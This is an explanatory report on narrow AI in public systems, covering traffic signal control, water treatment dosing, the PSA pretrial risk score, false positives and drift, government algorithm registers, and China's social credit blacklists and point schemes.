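# Narrow AI in public infrastructure: traffic signals, water treatment, official scoring and their risks

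## What narrow AI is and how it works

Narrow AI is the usual name for software that predicts, recommends or decides within one fixed task. Examples include the programs that time traffic lights, dose chlorine at a waterworks, or score a defendant before a bail hearing. Each can do only its own job. By contrast, people can use a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, for many tasks its developer never specified. The same model can draft a letter, translate it and write computer code.

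Narrow AI is limited in scope but not necessarily in ability. A chess program that beats every human player is still narrow because it can only play chess. This limited scope means the developer can usually state in advance what inputs the system takes and what outputs it can produce. One score used in American courts takes four facts about a person, allows 24 combinations of answers and returns a whole number from 1 to 6, so anyone with some patience could check every case by hand. Nobody can do that for a language model, because it accepts any text as input.

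### Techniques in public systems

The simplest narrow systems follow fixed rules. Traffic signals on a fixed-time plan, for example, change at times an engineer calculated in advance from average traffic, usually with separate plans for the morning and evening peaks.

A fuzzy rule can apply in part, whereas an ordinary rule either applies or does not. In water treatment, a fuzzy rule might be "if turbidity (cloudiness) is high, raise the dose of coagulant", a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. Suppose a reading counts as 60 per cent "high" and 40 per cent "medium", and the rules prescribe 40 milligrams per litre for high turbidity and 30 for medium. The controller uses the weighted average, 36 milligrams per litre.

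An optimiser searches for a good setting by trial. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes a British traffic system of the same name (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique). The system tests small changes to the signal timings in a computer model of the traffic and makes only those predicted to reduce delay and stops.

Regression fits a formula to past cases. To build a court score, for example, developers take records of people who did and did not miss a hearing and calculate how much weight to give each fact about them. A neural network is a far more flexible formula, made of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. A waterworks can train one on years of its own records to predict how much of a treatment chemical the incoming water will need.

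Only regression and neural networks learn from data in the usual sense, meaning that a calculation on past examples sets the numbers inside them. Engineers write fixed and fuzzy rules by hand, though they may tune them using recorded data. SCOOT constantly takes in new measurements but does not learn from them in this sense, because its method of turning them into signal timings stays the same.

People disagree over whether techniques that do not learn should be called AI. In everyday use, the term now mostly means machine learning. But the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, count even ladder logic, a standard way of writing on-off rules for industrial controllers, as AI that does not use machine learning in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Part of the dispute comes from the AI effect, the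 habit of calling a technique computation instead of AI once it works reliably and people understand it. The broad sense seems more useful for judging effects on the public, because a hand-written rule with a wrong cut-off can do a person the same harm as a learned formula with a wrong weight. A fair objection is that this sense comes close to making a thermostat an AI, and a statute on "AI systems" has to draw its own line.

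### The control loop

Signal controllers and dosing pumps belong to operational technology (OT), the programmable systems and devices that monitor or change physical equipment and processes. The basic unit of these systems is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a set point (the value the operators want) and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, then applies the correction. The cycle repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. This is called a closed loop, because the output affects the next input. In an open loop, settings chosen in advance control the output whatever happens, as with traffic lights on a fixed-time plan.

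Control systems rely mainly on two kinds of correction. One is feedforward, which responds to a measured disturbance before it takes effect. Suppose a waterworks treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 2 grams of chlorine to each, or 200 grams an hour. When demand rises and the flow meter reads 120, the controller immediately raises the feed to 240 grams an hour, before any under-dosed water reaches the outlet. This works only if 2 grams per cubic metre is still the right dose. If the river brings in more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, the flow meter cannot detect the change.

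A second sensor at the outlet therefore measures the chlorine that remains. Say that it reads 0.8 milligrams per litre against a set point of 1.0. The controller corrects the dose by some fraction of the shortfall, which is feedback, a correction after the result is in. With a fraction of one half, the whole calculation is

feed = flow × (base dose + ½ × (set point − reading)) = 120 × (2 + ½ × 0.2) = 252 grams an hour.

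The size of each correction matters because water takes time to travel from the pump to the outlet sensor. A controller that makes large corrections before the last one has shown up will overshoot, adding too much chlorine and then too little. Plants often combine feedforward control, which is fast but can be wrong, with feedback control, which catches the error later.

In many loops the controller also has to estimate something that no sensor measures directly. SCOOT, for example, estimates the queue at a traffic signal. Detectors in the road register vehicles at the upstream end of a street, well before the stop line. The computer adds the average travel time to work out when they will reach it. It puts those that arrive on red at the back of the estimated queue and assumes the queue drains at a set rate on green. It recalculates the resulting delay every few seconds and adjusts the signals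 accordingly.

Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be wrong, because some drivers park or turn off before the stop line and queues do not always drain at the assumed rate. They built in checks for these errors. If, over a few signal cycles, stationary vehicles usually cover the upstream detector before the estimated queue is long enough to reach it, the computer is probably underestimating the queue.

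### The points-based score

A risk score ranks people or cases by the estimated chance of some outcome. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. The system multiplies each of several facts about a person by a weight and adds up the results, and the case is treated differently if the total passes a threshold.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) works this way, and its point values are public. Judges in many parts of the United States consult it when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the tables for its three scales. The scale for failure to appear in court has four inputs. A charge already pending at the time of arrest adds 1 point, as does any earlier conviction. One missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 points, and two or more add 4. A missed hearing more than two years ago adds 1.

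For example, a defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed hearing last year gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, which converts to a score of 4 on the final scale of 1 to 6. A Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) lists the rate of failure to appear in court for each score, based on the data the developers used to build the scale.

| Total points | Final score | Failed to appear |
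|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 15% |
| 2 | 3 | 20% |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 31% |
| 5 or 6 | 5 | 35% |
| 7 | 6 | 40% |

The weights come from logistic regression on about 750,000 cases from the years 2001 to 2011. This method models the odds of an outcome, p/(1 − p), where p is its probability:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the person and each b is a number fitted to the data. Raising e to the power b₁ gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds multiply when x₁ goes up by one. According to Stanford Law School, the developers based the points on these odds ratios and rounded them so that the score would be easy to calculate and would apply better across different places. This conversion loses some precision because odds ratios multiply and points add. The main defence of this shortcut is that, in the developers' data, the failure rate rises with every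 step of the score.

A small difference between defendants can produce a large difference in estimated risk. On the PSA's separate scale for new arrests, being 22 or younger adds 2 points. Suppose that our defendant is 22, that the earlier conviction was a single misdemeanour, and that the defendant has never served a sentence. The total is 7 points, which gives a score of 5. At 23, the total would be 5 points and the score 4. In the developers' data, the rate of new criminal activity is 48 per cent at score 5 and 30 per cent at score 4. Turning 23 does not change a person's conduct that much. The percentages describe everyone with the same score, and one person's chance may be well above or below them.

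A score has no effect until someone ties it to an action. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each local court system must draw up a matrix that matches scores to release conditions, and the judge makes the final decision. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that a threshold can be set by how many people the budget covers or by weighing one kind of error against the other. They add that a risk threshold selects the people most likely to have the bad outcome, who may not be those the action would help most. For example, supervision might help a medium-risk defendant much more than a very high-risk one. To target by benefit, an agency would have to estimate how much supervision would help each kind of person, which is harder than estimating risk.

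### False positives, base rates and drift

A false positive is a case that the system flags although nothing is wrong with it. Suppose a county supervises every defendant with a score above 3. Of each 100 released defendants with a score of 4 in the developers' data, 31 missed a hearing, and the other 69 would be false positives. Even if supervision always prevented missed hearings, supervising the whole group would make sense only if a missed hearing were at least 69/31, or about 2.2, times as bad as a needless supervision order. This ratio cannot be calculated from the regression, so someone has to choose it. A county that copies a threshold from elsewhere also accepts a ratio, possibly without discussing it.

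The share of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the population being scored. A fraud score might catch 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest ones. Among 10,000 claims with a base rate of 10 per cent, it would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, so a third of the flags would be false. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the same score would flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of the flags would be false.

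Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that in some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to develop it. Thresholds based on the original data therefore overstate the danger, which they say leads courts to detain too many people.

Drift is a system's loss of accuracy as conditions change from those reflected in the data used to build it. The PSA's data end in 2011, and a court that has since reformed bail or added support for defendants may see fewer missed hearings at every score. Liu and colleagues mention the term "zombie predictions" for estimates that overstate risk because they don't account for such reforms. Systems that don't use machine learning can drift too. Fixed-time signal plans are based on traffic counts, and Hunt and colleagues observed that in many towns the counts were months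 or years out of date.

### How errors come to light

When the dosing controller gets the chlorine wrong, the outlet sensor shows the error within minutes, and the controller adjusts the dose based on the new reading. This depends on the sensor working and measuring the right thing. Scores used to make decisions about people often get no such feedback. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have come to court, so if the score was wrong, the data will not show it.

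Liu and colleagues express this in the notation of causal inference. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the authority acts and Y(0) if it does not, and only the one that matches the actual decision can be observed. The PSA's developers faced this problem from the start because their 750,000 cases include only defendants whom a court had released at some point before trial, so the data contain no outcomes for people who stayed in jail throughout.

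Even an observed outcome can mislead, because the decision may have helped cause it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make reoffending more likely. If a prediction of reoffending leads to high bail, the prediction may then look accurate partly because of the bail.

Retraining on new data, the obvious remedy for drift, can make a model worse when outcomes are known only for the people it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, retold here in terms of loans. Nine applicants in ten belong to group A and one in ten to group B, and all of them would repay. The lender starts with a model that slightly favours B and accepts only applicants from B, all of whom repay. One round of retraining on these results raises the weight on group membership to the highest value the model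 allows, whereas a lender who could see every outcome would give it no weight. This happens even though nobody's behaviour has changed and all the lender's records are correct.

The proposed remedy is to assume the worst, within known limits, about the people the lender turned away. In lending experiments, this came close to the results of retraining with complete information. It needs a believable range for how those people would have behaved, and where nothing is known, that range is 0 to 100 per cent.

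The action taken on a score determines which errors stay hidden. Detention hides false positives. A fraud score that only triggers an investigation hides false negatives, because investigators can discover that a flagged claimant is honest but will not look at the frauds the score missed. An agency can get some of the missing evidence by ignoring the score for a small random sample of cases and recording what happens. This means investigating some people who are not under suspicion, or releasing some defendants whom the court would otherwise have held. Releasing defendants is much harder to defend in public than taking an extra chlorine reading at a water plant.

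## Where narrow AI runs and why it was adopted

Governments, utilities and lenders were running narrow AI decades before chatbots, usually under plainer names such as traffic control, scoring or forecasting.

### From the 1950s to the 1990s

Lenders were among the first adopters. In 1958 the American firm Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first credit scorecard, which rated borrowers by points. Cities followed in the early 1960s, when computers began to control traffic signals over data lines to each junction. By the start of the 1980s there were about 250 such systems worldwide, according to Hunt and colleagues. Most ran fixed-time plans, so the computer's job was to coordinate the junctions and check that the signals were working.

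Signals that respond to traffic proved harder to build. Some cities tried an intermediate approach in which the computer chose a stored plan to suit the measured flow, but the evidence available to Hunt and colleagues suggested no consistent gain over fixed plans. Their laboratory began work on SCOOT in 1973.

In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find employees drawing benefits they might not be entitled to. This technique, called data-matching, uses software to link two sets of records about the same person and flag any conflict between them. It needs one rule for deciding that two records belong to the same person and another for what counts as a conflict, but no statistical model. Data-matching later helped produce false debts on a large scale in Australia.

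The subway in Sendai, Japan, opened in 1987 with a fuzzy controller driving its trains. Fuzzy rules were also reaching water plants at about that time. Neural networks arrived in electricity control rooms in the 1990s. *An implementation of a neural network based load forecasting model* (Papalexopoulos, Hao and Peng, 1994) describes one built for the control centre of Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility. A few years later, 32 utilities in the United States and Canada were using the same neural-network forecaster, according to *ANNSTLF*, a paper named after the system.

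### What made these tasks suitable

Running traffic signals takes more decisions than any staff could make. A signal cycle lasts 40 to 120 seconds. With 90-second cycles, a town with 100 junctions runs 4,000 cycles an hour. A police officer can direct traffic well at one junction but cannot coordinate it with the other 99.

Fixed plans avoid this problem, but Hunt and colleagues describe them as a heavy burden on engineers, who must keep collecting traffic counts, calculating new plans and checking how they work on the street. SCOOT therefore appealed partly because it would save a few specialists time.

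Electricity forecasting had a different attraction, in that its accuracy was easy to check. A utility must decide a day ahead which power stations to have ready. If its forecast is too low, it may have to buy expensive power at short notice, and if it is too high, it pays for power stations it doesn't need. If it forecasts 10,000 megawatts for 6 p.m. and demand turns out to be 10,300, it knows by 7 p.m. that its forecast was 300 megawatts too low. It can also run a new forecaster beside the old one for a year and compare their errors before relying on the new one.

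The technique suited the problem too. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, so a straight line relating demand to temperature fits badly. McMenamin and Monforte (1998), in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, explained the networks to economists as flexible nonlinear equations that nonlinear least squares can estimate. In symbols, the fitting procedure looks for weights w that minimise

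Σ (Lₜ − f(xₜ, w))²,

where Lₜ is the actual demand in hour t, xₜ holds the facts known beforehand, such as the expected temperature and the day of the week, and f is the network's prediction. The sum measures the error that the utility wants to reduce, although squaring treats a shortfall and a surplus of the same size as equally bad, which their costs may not be.

The controller on the Sendai subway could only choose a notch, meaning a step of power or braking. Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara (2002), in *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control*, set out a method that predicts how the train will behave and applies rules drawn from the experience of skilled drivers, so that every train could use the best drivers' skill. The aims included safety, a comfortable ride and stopping close to the platform mark.

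A short list of actions also made the controller easier to test. Togai InfraLogic, a maker of fuzzy-logic chips, reported in a slide presentation that the system was first proposed to the government in 1978 and that permission to operate came only after 300,000 simulations and 3,000 runs with empty trains. These counts are best treated as approximate, because the company had an interest in promoting fuzzy logic and gave the start of service as 1986, a year early.

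Khanbaghi and Malhame (1994), in *Reducing Travel Energy Costs for a Subway Train via Fuzzy Logic Controls*, simulated two fuzzy logic controllers as replacements for a subway's existing controller, which used a standard feedback formula. One brought practically no improvement. The other cut energy use by 6 per cent on average and slightly shortened journeys. The gain seems to have depended on the particular design, and a simulation cannot show how large it would be on a real line.

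Cost also mattered. Hunt and colleagues cite surveys from the mid and later 1960s in which computerised signals were likely to repay their capital cost within a year. Most cities would find that hard to refuse, even though the savings were in travellers' time and vehicle running costs and did not go to the city. If 20,000 drivers each save a minute a day, the total is 333 hours a day, which looks like a large return when those hours are given a monetary value, even if few of the drivers notice the minute.

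Political pressure was a bigger reason for adoption in benefit offices. A government that has promised to cut fraud can announce a data-matching programme long before anyone has counted the wrong matches. That pressure continues. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the second Trump administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to use modern technology against "waste, fraud, and abuse".

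### Where the reasons fail for people

The argument from volume also applies, at least in part, to offices that deal with people. One British government tool processes about 25,000 scanned letters a day and flags writers who may need urgent help, according to the UK government's online register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*. Staff would struggle to read that many letters quickly enough. High volume is a good reason to let software sort the letters, but a much weaker reason to let it decide benefit claims, because a claim, unlike a traffic signal, can usually wait until the next day.

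The argument that narrow AI has a measurable objective mostly fails for benefit offices, which, unlike power companies, do not see the outcome of every case. An office can test a score on old cases before using it, as Sendai's engineers tested their controller on empty trains, but some of those outcomes are also missing. Copying experts is hard too, because there is no measure of which fraud investigators have good instincts that is as plain as how close a train driver stops to the mark.

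Mistakes based on a fraud score are harder to undo than a train controller's, even though the score may seem to involve fewer actions, since the office either investigates or does not. The controller can correct a badly chosen notch a moment later. If a family's payments stop for two months, they may fall behind on the rent, and paying the arrears afterwards will not undo all of the harm.

The payback calculation also changes, because the agency keeps the money it recovers, while honest claimants bear much of the harm when they are wrongly investigated. The agency loses little beyond staff time on those cases. Credit scoring falls somewhere in between, because a lender loses the profit on a loan when it turns away a good customer, so it has a financial reason to avoid rejecting good customers as well as accepting bad ones. Of the reasons for adoption, political pressure probably carries over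 best from systems that control machines to systems that judge people, but it is also the weakest evidence that a system works.

### What the registers count

Several governments now publish lists of the algorithms they use.

| Register | Latest total | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI use case inventory | 3,611 uses (April 2026) | Federal agencies, except the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
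| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) | 125 records (April 2026) | Central government |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 descriptions (June 2026) | Public bodies at all levels that choose to join |

The totals are not comparable because each register defines an entry differently. Even a single register's growth is hard to determine. The American figure comes from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which reports a 105 per cent rise from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings puts the rise at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130.

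Some of the rise reflects fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase on Brookings' baseline. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that actual use had not changed much and that the agency was now listing research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Not every entry is a working system, either. About 9 per cent of the uses had already been retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of those with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

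Much of the recent growth is in general-purpose models. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 11 agencies. Their entries for generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. This increase accounted for nearly half of the agencies' total growth in entries.

The 2025 inventory lists 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, safety or infrastructure. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on managing risk. It also found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but downgraded in 2025, including software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Agencies justified more than half of these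 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine when software informs a human decision, and that a much clearer test would be whether the AI is part of the process at all.

The British register has grown from just over 70 records in May 2025, a figure given in *Working in the open*, by the government's digital service (GDS). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the current total and reports that departments met a target of publishing every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. That target did not cover the departments' attached public bodies. The entries include chatbots, tools for drafting letters, a fraud-risk model for advances of Universal Credit (the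 main British benefit for people on low incomes) and a mortgage repayment calculator.

In the Netherlands, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 513 participating organisations. It classifies 41 of the published descriptions as high-risk AI, 653 as "impactful" and the rest as other algorithms. Coverage is patchy. Only 6 of the 25 regional bodies for fire and disaster response and 2 of the 25 regional health services had published anything.

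### Why older systems go missing

Inventories omit many systems because of how they define AI. The American inventory follows a White House memorandum, whose wording is reproduced in the federal housing department's glossary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Definitions*. The definition includes even very simple systems, such as a regression with four inputs, but leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". On a plain reading, that excludes a fixed-time signal plan, a hand-written fuzzy controller and a data-matching rule, even one that stops somebody's benefit.

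The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) uses a broader term, "algorithmic tool", but requires a department to publish a record only if a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. The policy lists forecasts of energy grid use, road and rail use and flood risk as examples outside its scope, because they are not used to decide anything about individuals. This limit is reasonable for a register meant to protect people from unfair decisions, but it makes the register a poor guide to algorithmic tools in infrastructure.

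The level of government matters at least as much. Cities usually run traffic lights, and local utilities or private companies run waterworks, so a register of central government would miss most of them whatever definition it used. The Dutch Algorithm Register is open to municipalities and water authorities and accepts hand-written rules. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first.

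Even a broad register depends on public bodies filling it in. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament in 2025 that the tax office had 84 impactful algorithms and had dealt with 39 of them, which produced 35 published entries after some were merged. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment said that registration competes for scarce IT staff with other work, including the modernisation of old systems. Amsterdam has published 69 descriptions, more than any other Dutch municipality, yet the city's audit office had earlier found that Amsterdam did not have a good picture of which algorithms it used, according to *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*, a report in the Dutch local government outlet Gemeente.nu.

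Old software is especially easy to overlook in such a search. It may have come installed in a pump controller or signal cabinet, the people who bought it may have retired, and its operators may never have thought of it as AI. American agencies have trouble even with newer systems, and Brookings reports that some offices are unsure what to list. The inventory also omits any AI that DOGE has used.

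There is no equivalent list for critical infrastructure. In 2026 the research institute RAND Europe was working with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on a way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of essential services. The project started from the premise, stated in its description, *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, that there is limited visibility of where operators use AI, how far they depend on it and whether they could recover if it failed. The planned framework covers how exposed a sector is to AI, what could make it fragile (such as reliance on a single vendor, or staff losing the skill to run a plant by hand) and how mature its safeguards are. Its detailed evidence comes from energy and water.

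*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that infrastructure companies have established channels for sharing news of cyber threats but nothing similar for AI problems. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) recommends that energy companies tell their regulator when they intend to deploy AI. That would help with new systems, but companies would not have to report a load forecaster that has been running since the 1990s.

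## China's social credit system: laws and field research

China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, official records and local point schemes. Officials use them to reward people and companies that obey the law and honour their contracts, and to punish those that don't. People outside China often describe the system as an AI that gives every citizen a score, and some scholars expected it to become roughly that. Liang (2018) wrote that the government aimed to give every individual and organisation a computational score by 2020, based on their social and economic activities.

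China has no all-encompassing national social credit score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a MERICS study of official documents by Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee, found that such a score was not part of the original plan. Most of the work went into digital files that record whether people and companies obey the law. Drinhausen and Brussee describe the system as the least digitised of China's monitoring systems, with people making the decisions. The current central guidelines, issued in 2025 by the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council (*中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*), mention blockchain and big data but not artificial intelligence.

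The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas divide the system into four types, according to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of their work by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. The four types are blacklists for serious breaches of the law, a state-run system of financial credit reports, commercial scores from technology companies, and point schemes run by cities. Only the commercial scores use algorithms to predict how creditworthy somebody is.

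### From an unpaid judgment to a blocked ticket

The courts' list of "dishonest judgment debtors" probably has the clearest effect on individuals. The Supreme People's Court started it in 2013 because people who won lawsuits often could not collect what the other side owed.

Suppose a court orders a shopkeeper to repay a loan of 200,000 yuan, about $29,000. The shopkeeper does not pay, and the lender asks the court to enforce the judgment. China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains that the court can put the shopkeeper on the list of dishonest judgment debtors only if the shopkeeper has also done something dishonest. The South China Morning Post's *China’s high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs, travel* gives examples that include altering bank statements and falsifying evidence.

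The court also has to judge whether the shopkeeper could pay. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the legislature, says that courts do not list debtors who have no assets and can give a grace period to those who are willing to pay and might be able to. Xinhua's *China to give grace period to people on credit blacklists* (2020) says this period lasts one to three months.

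If the court lists the shopkeeper, a public website shows the shopkeeper's name and part of the identity card number (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). The court also sends the record to government departments, banks and companies. When the shopkeeper next tries to book a flight or a high-speed train, the booking system finds the identity number on the list and refuses the sale.

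Once a debtor pays, the court removes the name from its list, but copies elsewhere can last longer. China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019) cites a study of nine objections that the central bank's Jiangsu branch handled in 2016. Most came from people who had paid and left the court's list but whose bank credit reports still showed the debt. Objections of this kind took 35 days on average.

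| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| The lender applies for enforcement | The lender |
| The court lists the shopkeeper or allows more time | The court |
| Agencies, banks and transport companies receive the record | Software, once the court has made the entry |
| The booking system refuses a ticket | Software, by matching the identity number |
| The court lifts the spending ban for a time, for example for medical treatment | The court |
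| The court removes the name after payment | The court |
| Other databases delete their copies | Each database's operator, sometimes late |

The software in this chain only matches data, as the American welfare checks of 1977 did, and makes no predictions about the shopkeeper. It also misses some people. Cao reports that a debtor named Gu bought air and high-speed rail tickets despite the ban and made 25 trips abroad. A court in Jiangsu later convicted him.

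By March 2018, courts had published 9.96 million listings and blocked 10.15 million purchases of air tickets and 3.91 million of high-speed rail tickets, according to China Justice Observer. About 2.2 million people had paid under this pressure. That is roughly one payer for every 4.5 listings, though one person can have several listings. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell from these figures how many would have paid anyway.

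The list has since begun to shrink. In 2024 courts added 2.457 million entries, 23.4 per cent fewer than in 2023, while 2.821 million came off, according to court data repeated by Zhitong Caijing (2025). The total fell again in 2025, by 5.2 per cent. A court official called the trend a "positive signal". But the court's annual report mentions the fall in the same sentence as the grace periods and the rule on debtors without assets, which would shrink the list even if debtors paid no more than before.

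### Blacklists and company records

Regulators keep their own blacklists for serious violations in their fields, as well as "red lists" of companies and people with good records. Companies are fairly easy to track across lists because each has a single identification number, the unified social credit code. The files hold fairly concrete facts. China Briefing's *China's Social Credit System* mentions, for instance, engineering projects that failed to pay migrant workers.

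Being listed as a serious offender can cost a company far more than the original fine. Interesse (2025) explains in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that, under the 2025 guidelines, listed companies face bans on receiving government funds or tax incentives and on issuing securities. The guidelines also add new lists for real estate, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts.

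The central government does plan something like a national rating for companies. LexisNexis' *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) summarises a plan to combine the state's evaluation of each company with evaluations from the market. Under the guidelines, regulators are to supervise companies differently according to their ratings. An inspector might, for example, visit a poorly rated food factory twice a year and a well-rated one every second year. Used this way, the rating is a risk score, and as with a fraud score, inspectors are less likely to find problems in the cases it marks as low risk.

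### Points in Rongcheng and other cities

City schemes come closest to the popular image of social credit, but by SCCEI's count only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities have one. The best known is in Rongcheng, in Shandong province. *Hobbling Big Brother* notes that the Communist Party has named Rongcheng a model city.

Rongcheng's residents start with 1,000 points and are graded from AAA down to D, according to econlife (2018). They lose 5 points for a traffic ticket and gain 30 for a heroic act. Villages also award points. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes a village where a man got 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop and another villager got 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. Villagers lose points for littering or neglecting elderly parents, and high scorers receive extra rice, cooking oil and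 cash.

A resident who starts with 1,000 points, loses 5 for a traffic ticket and gains 30 for donating a television would have 1,025. Drunk driving puts the driver in grade C regardless of the total. In 2018 most residents had an A.

Officials in Rongcheng chose the points to express how much they approve or disapprove of an act, and the points do not forecast any particular event. The PSA, the American court score, also adds up points, but anyone with the data can check whether people with high scores miss more hearings. In Rongcheng, clerks can record a fact wrongly, but there is no other error rate to measure, and "false positive" has no clear meaning.

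Liu and Rona-Tas studied one such scheme in a city of a million people, which they gave the pseudonym Meritown. They analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other local documents, observed three communities between 2019 and 2022, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. The scheme scored every adult. Its rulebook had 124 rules that rewarded conduct and 265 that punished it. Agencies such as the traffic police supplied some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees reported everyday behaviour, such as how people disposed of their rubbish.

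The law already covered about two-thirds of the punished acts. Punishing the rest gave local officials new power. Two-thirds of the political offences, for example, involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. During the pandemic, the city quickly added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control. Residents graded AAA got benefits such as a discount on heating bills, while those graded D faced police monitoring.

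Combining unlike behaviours in one score also produced some strange equivalences. A resident who lost 50 points for abusing a family member could win them back with 300 hours of volunteering. The rules also treated groups unequally. Rural residents faced 28 per cent of the penalties and had 6 per cent of the reward opportunities, while urban residents faced 12 per cent of the penalties and had 48 per cent of the opportunities. Meritown tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other Chinese city, so most other schemes are probably milder.

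In Suqian, residents graded A+ get 20 per cent off when they top up a bus card and can keep library books for two months, under the city government's *关于应用信用积分等级对守信个人实施联合激励的实施细则* (2025). The Taicang city government's *太仓市自然人娄城信用积分管理办法(试行)* (2019) places anyone on the court's debtor list directly in the lowest class, so one unpaid judgment can bring two sets of penalties.

Drinhausen and Brussee found that pilots using points to push people to do more than the law requires had ended or become voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with Meritown's score for every adult. Meritown may have changed its rules since 2019, or its practice may differ from what central documents describe.

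Sesame Credit, which many accounts confuse with these schemes, is a private score run by a subsidiary of Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. MERICS places it outside the official system, but the two have exchanged data. In September 2016 the high court of Zhejiang province signed an agreement with the company, so that a judge's decision could also affect a person's private score. Sesame Credit would include the court's debtors in its evaluations and pass the information to its partner banks.

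### The law from 2014 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the social credit system in a plan for 2014 to 2020. Ministries and cities then wrote thousands of documents without a clear shared definition of "credit". By November 2020 the central government was worried enough to devote a cabinet meeting to the subject. *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, analysed the meeting at the time. The government published a draft national law for comment in 2022. In January 2026 NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as not yet enacted.

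China has no social credit law, so the main source of rules is the 2025 guidelines from the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council. The guidelines allow local governments to rate individuals and use the ratings as a reference for rewards. They forbid the use of private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away a right or adds a duty must be based on a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation.

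Local regulations still leave cities a lot of discretion. The Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee passed the *朝阳市社会信用条例* in June 2026. It defines social credit as the state of acting in good faith, obeying legal duties and carrying out agreed ones, which could cover almost any broken promise.

Other recent rules are narrower. The *信用修复管理办法*, issued by the national planning agency (NDRC) and in force since April 2026, gives people and companies a right to "credit repair". Once they correct a breach, agencies must lift the penalties and stop publishing and sharing the record. In the same month, GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reported a new national catalogue with 13 categories of credit information and a list of 14 punitive measures.

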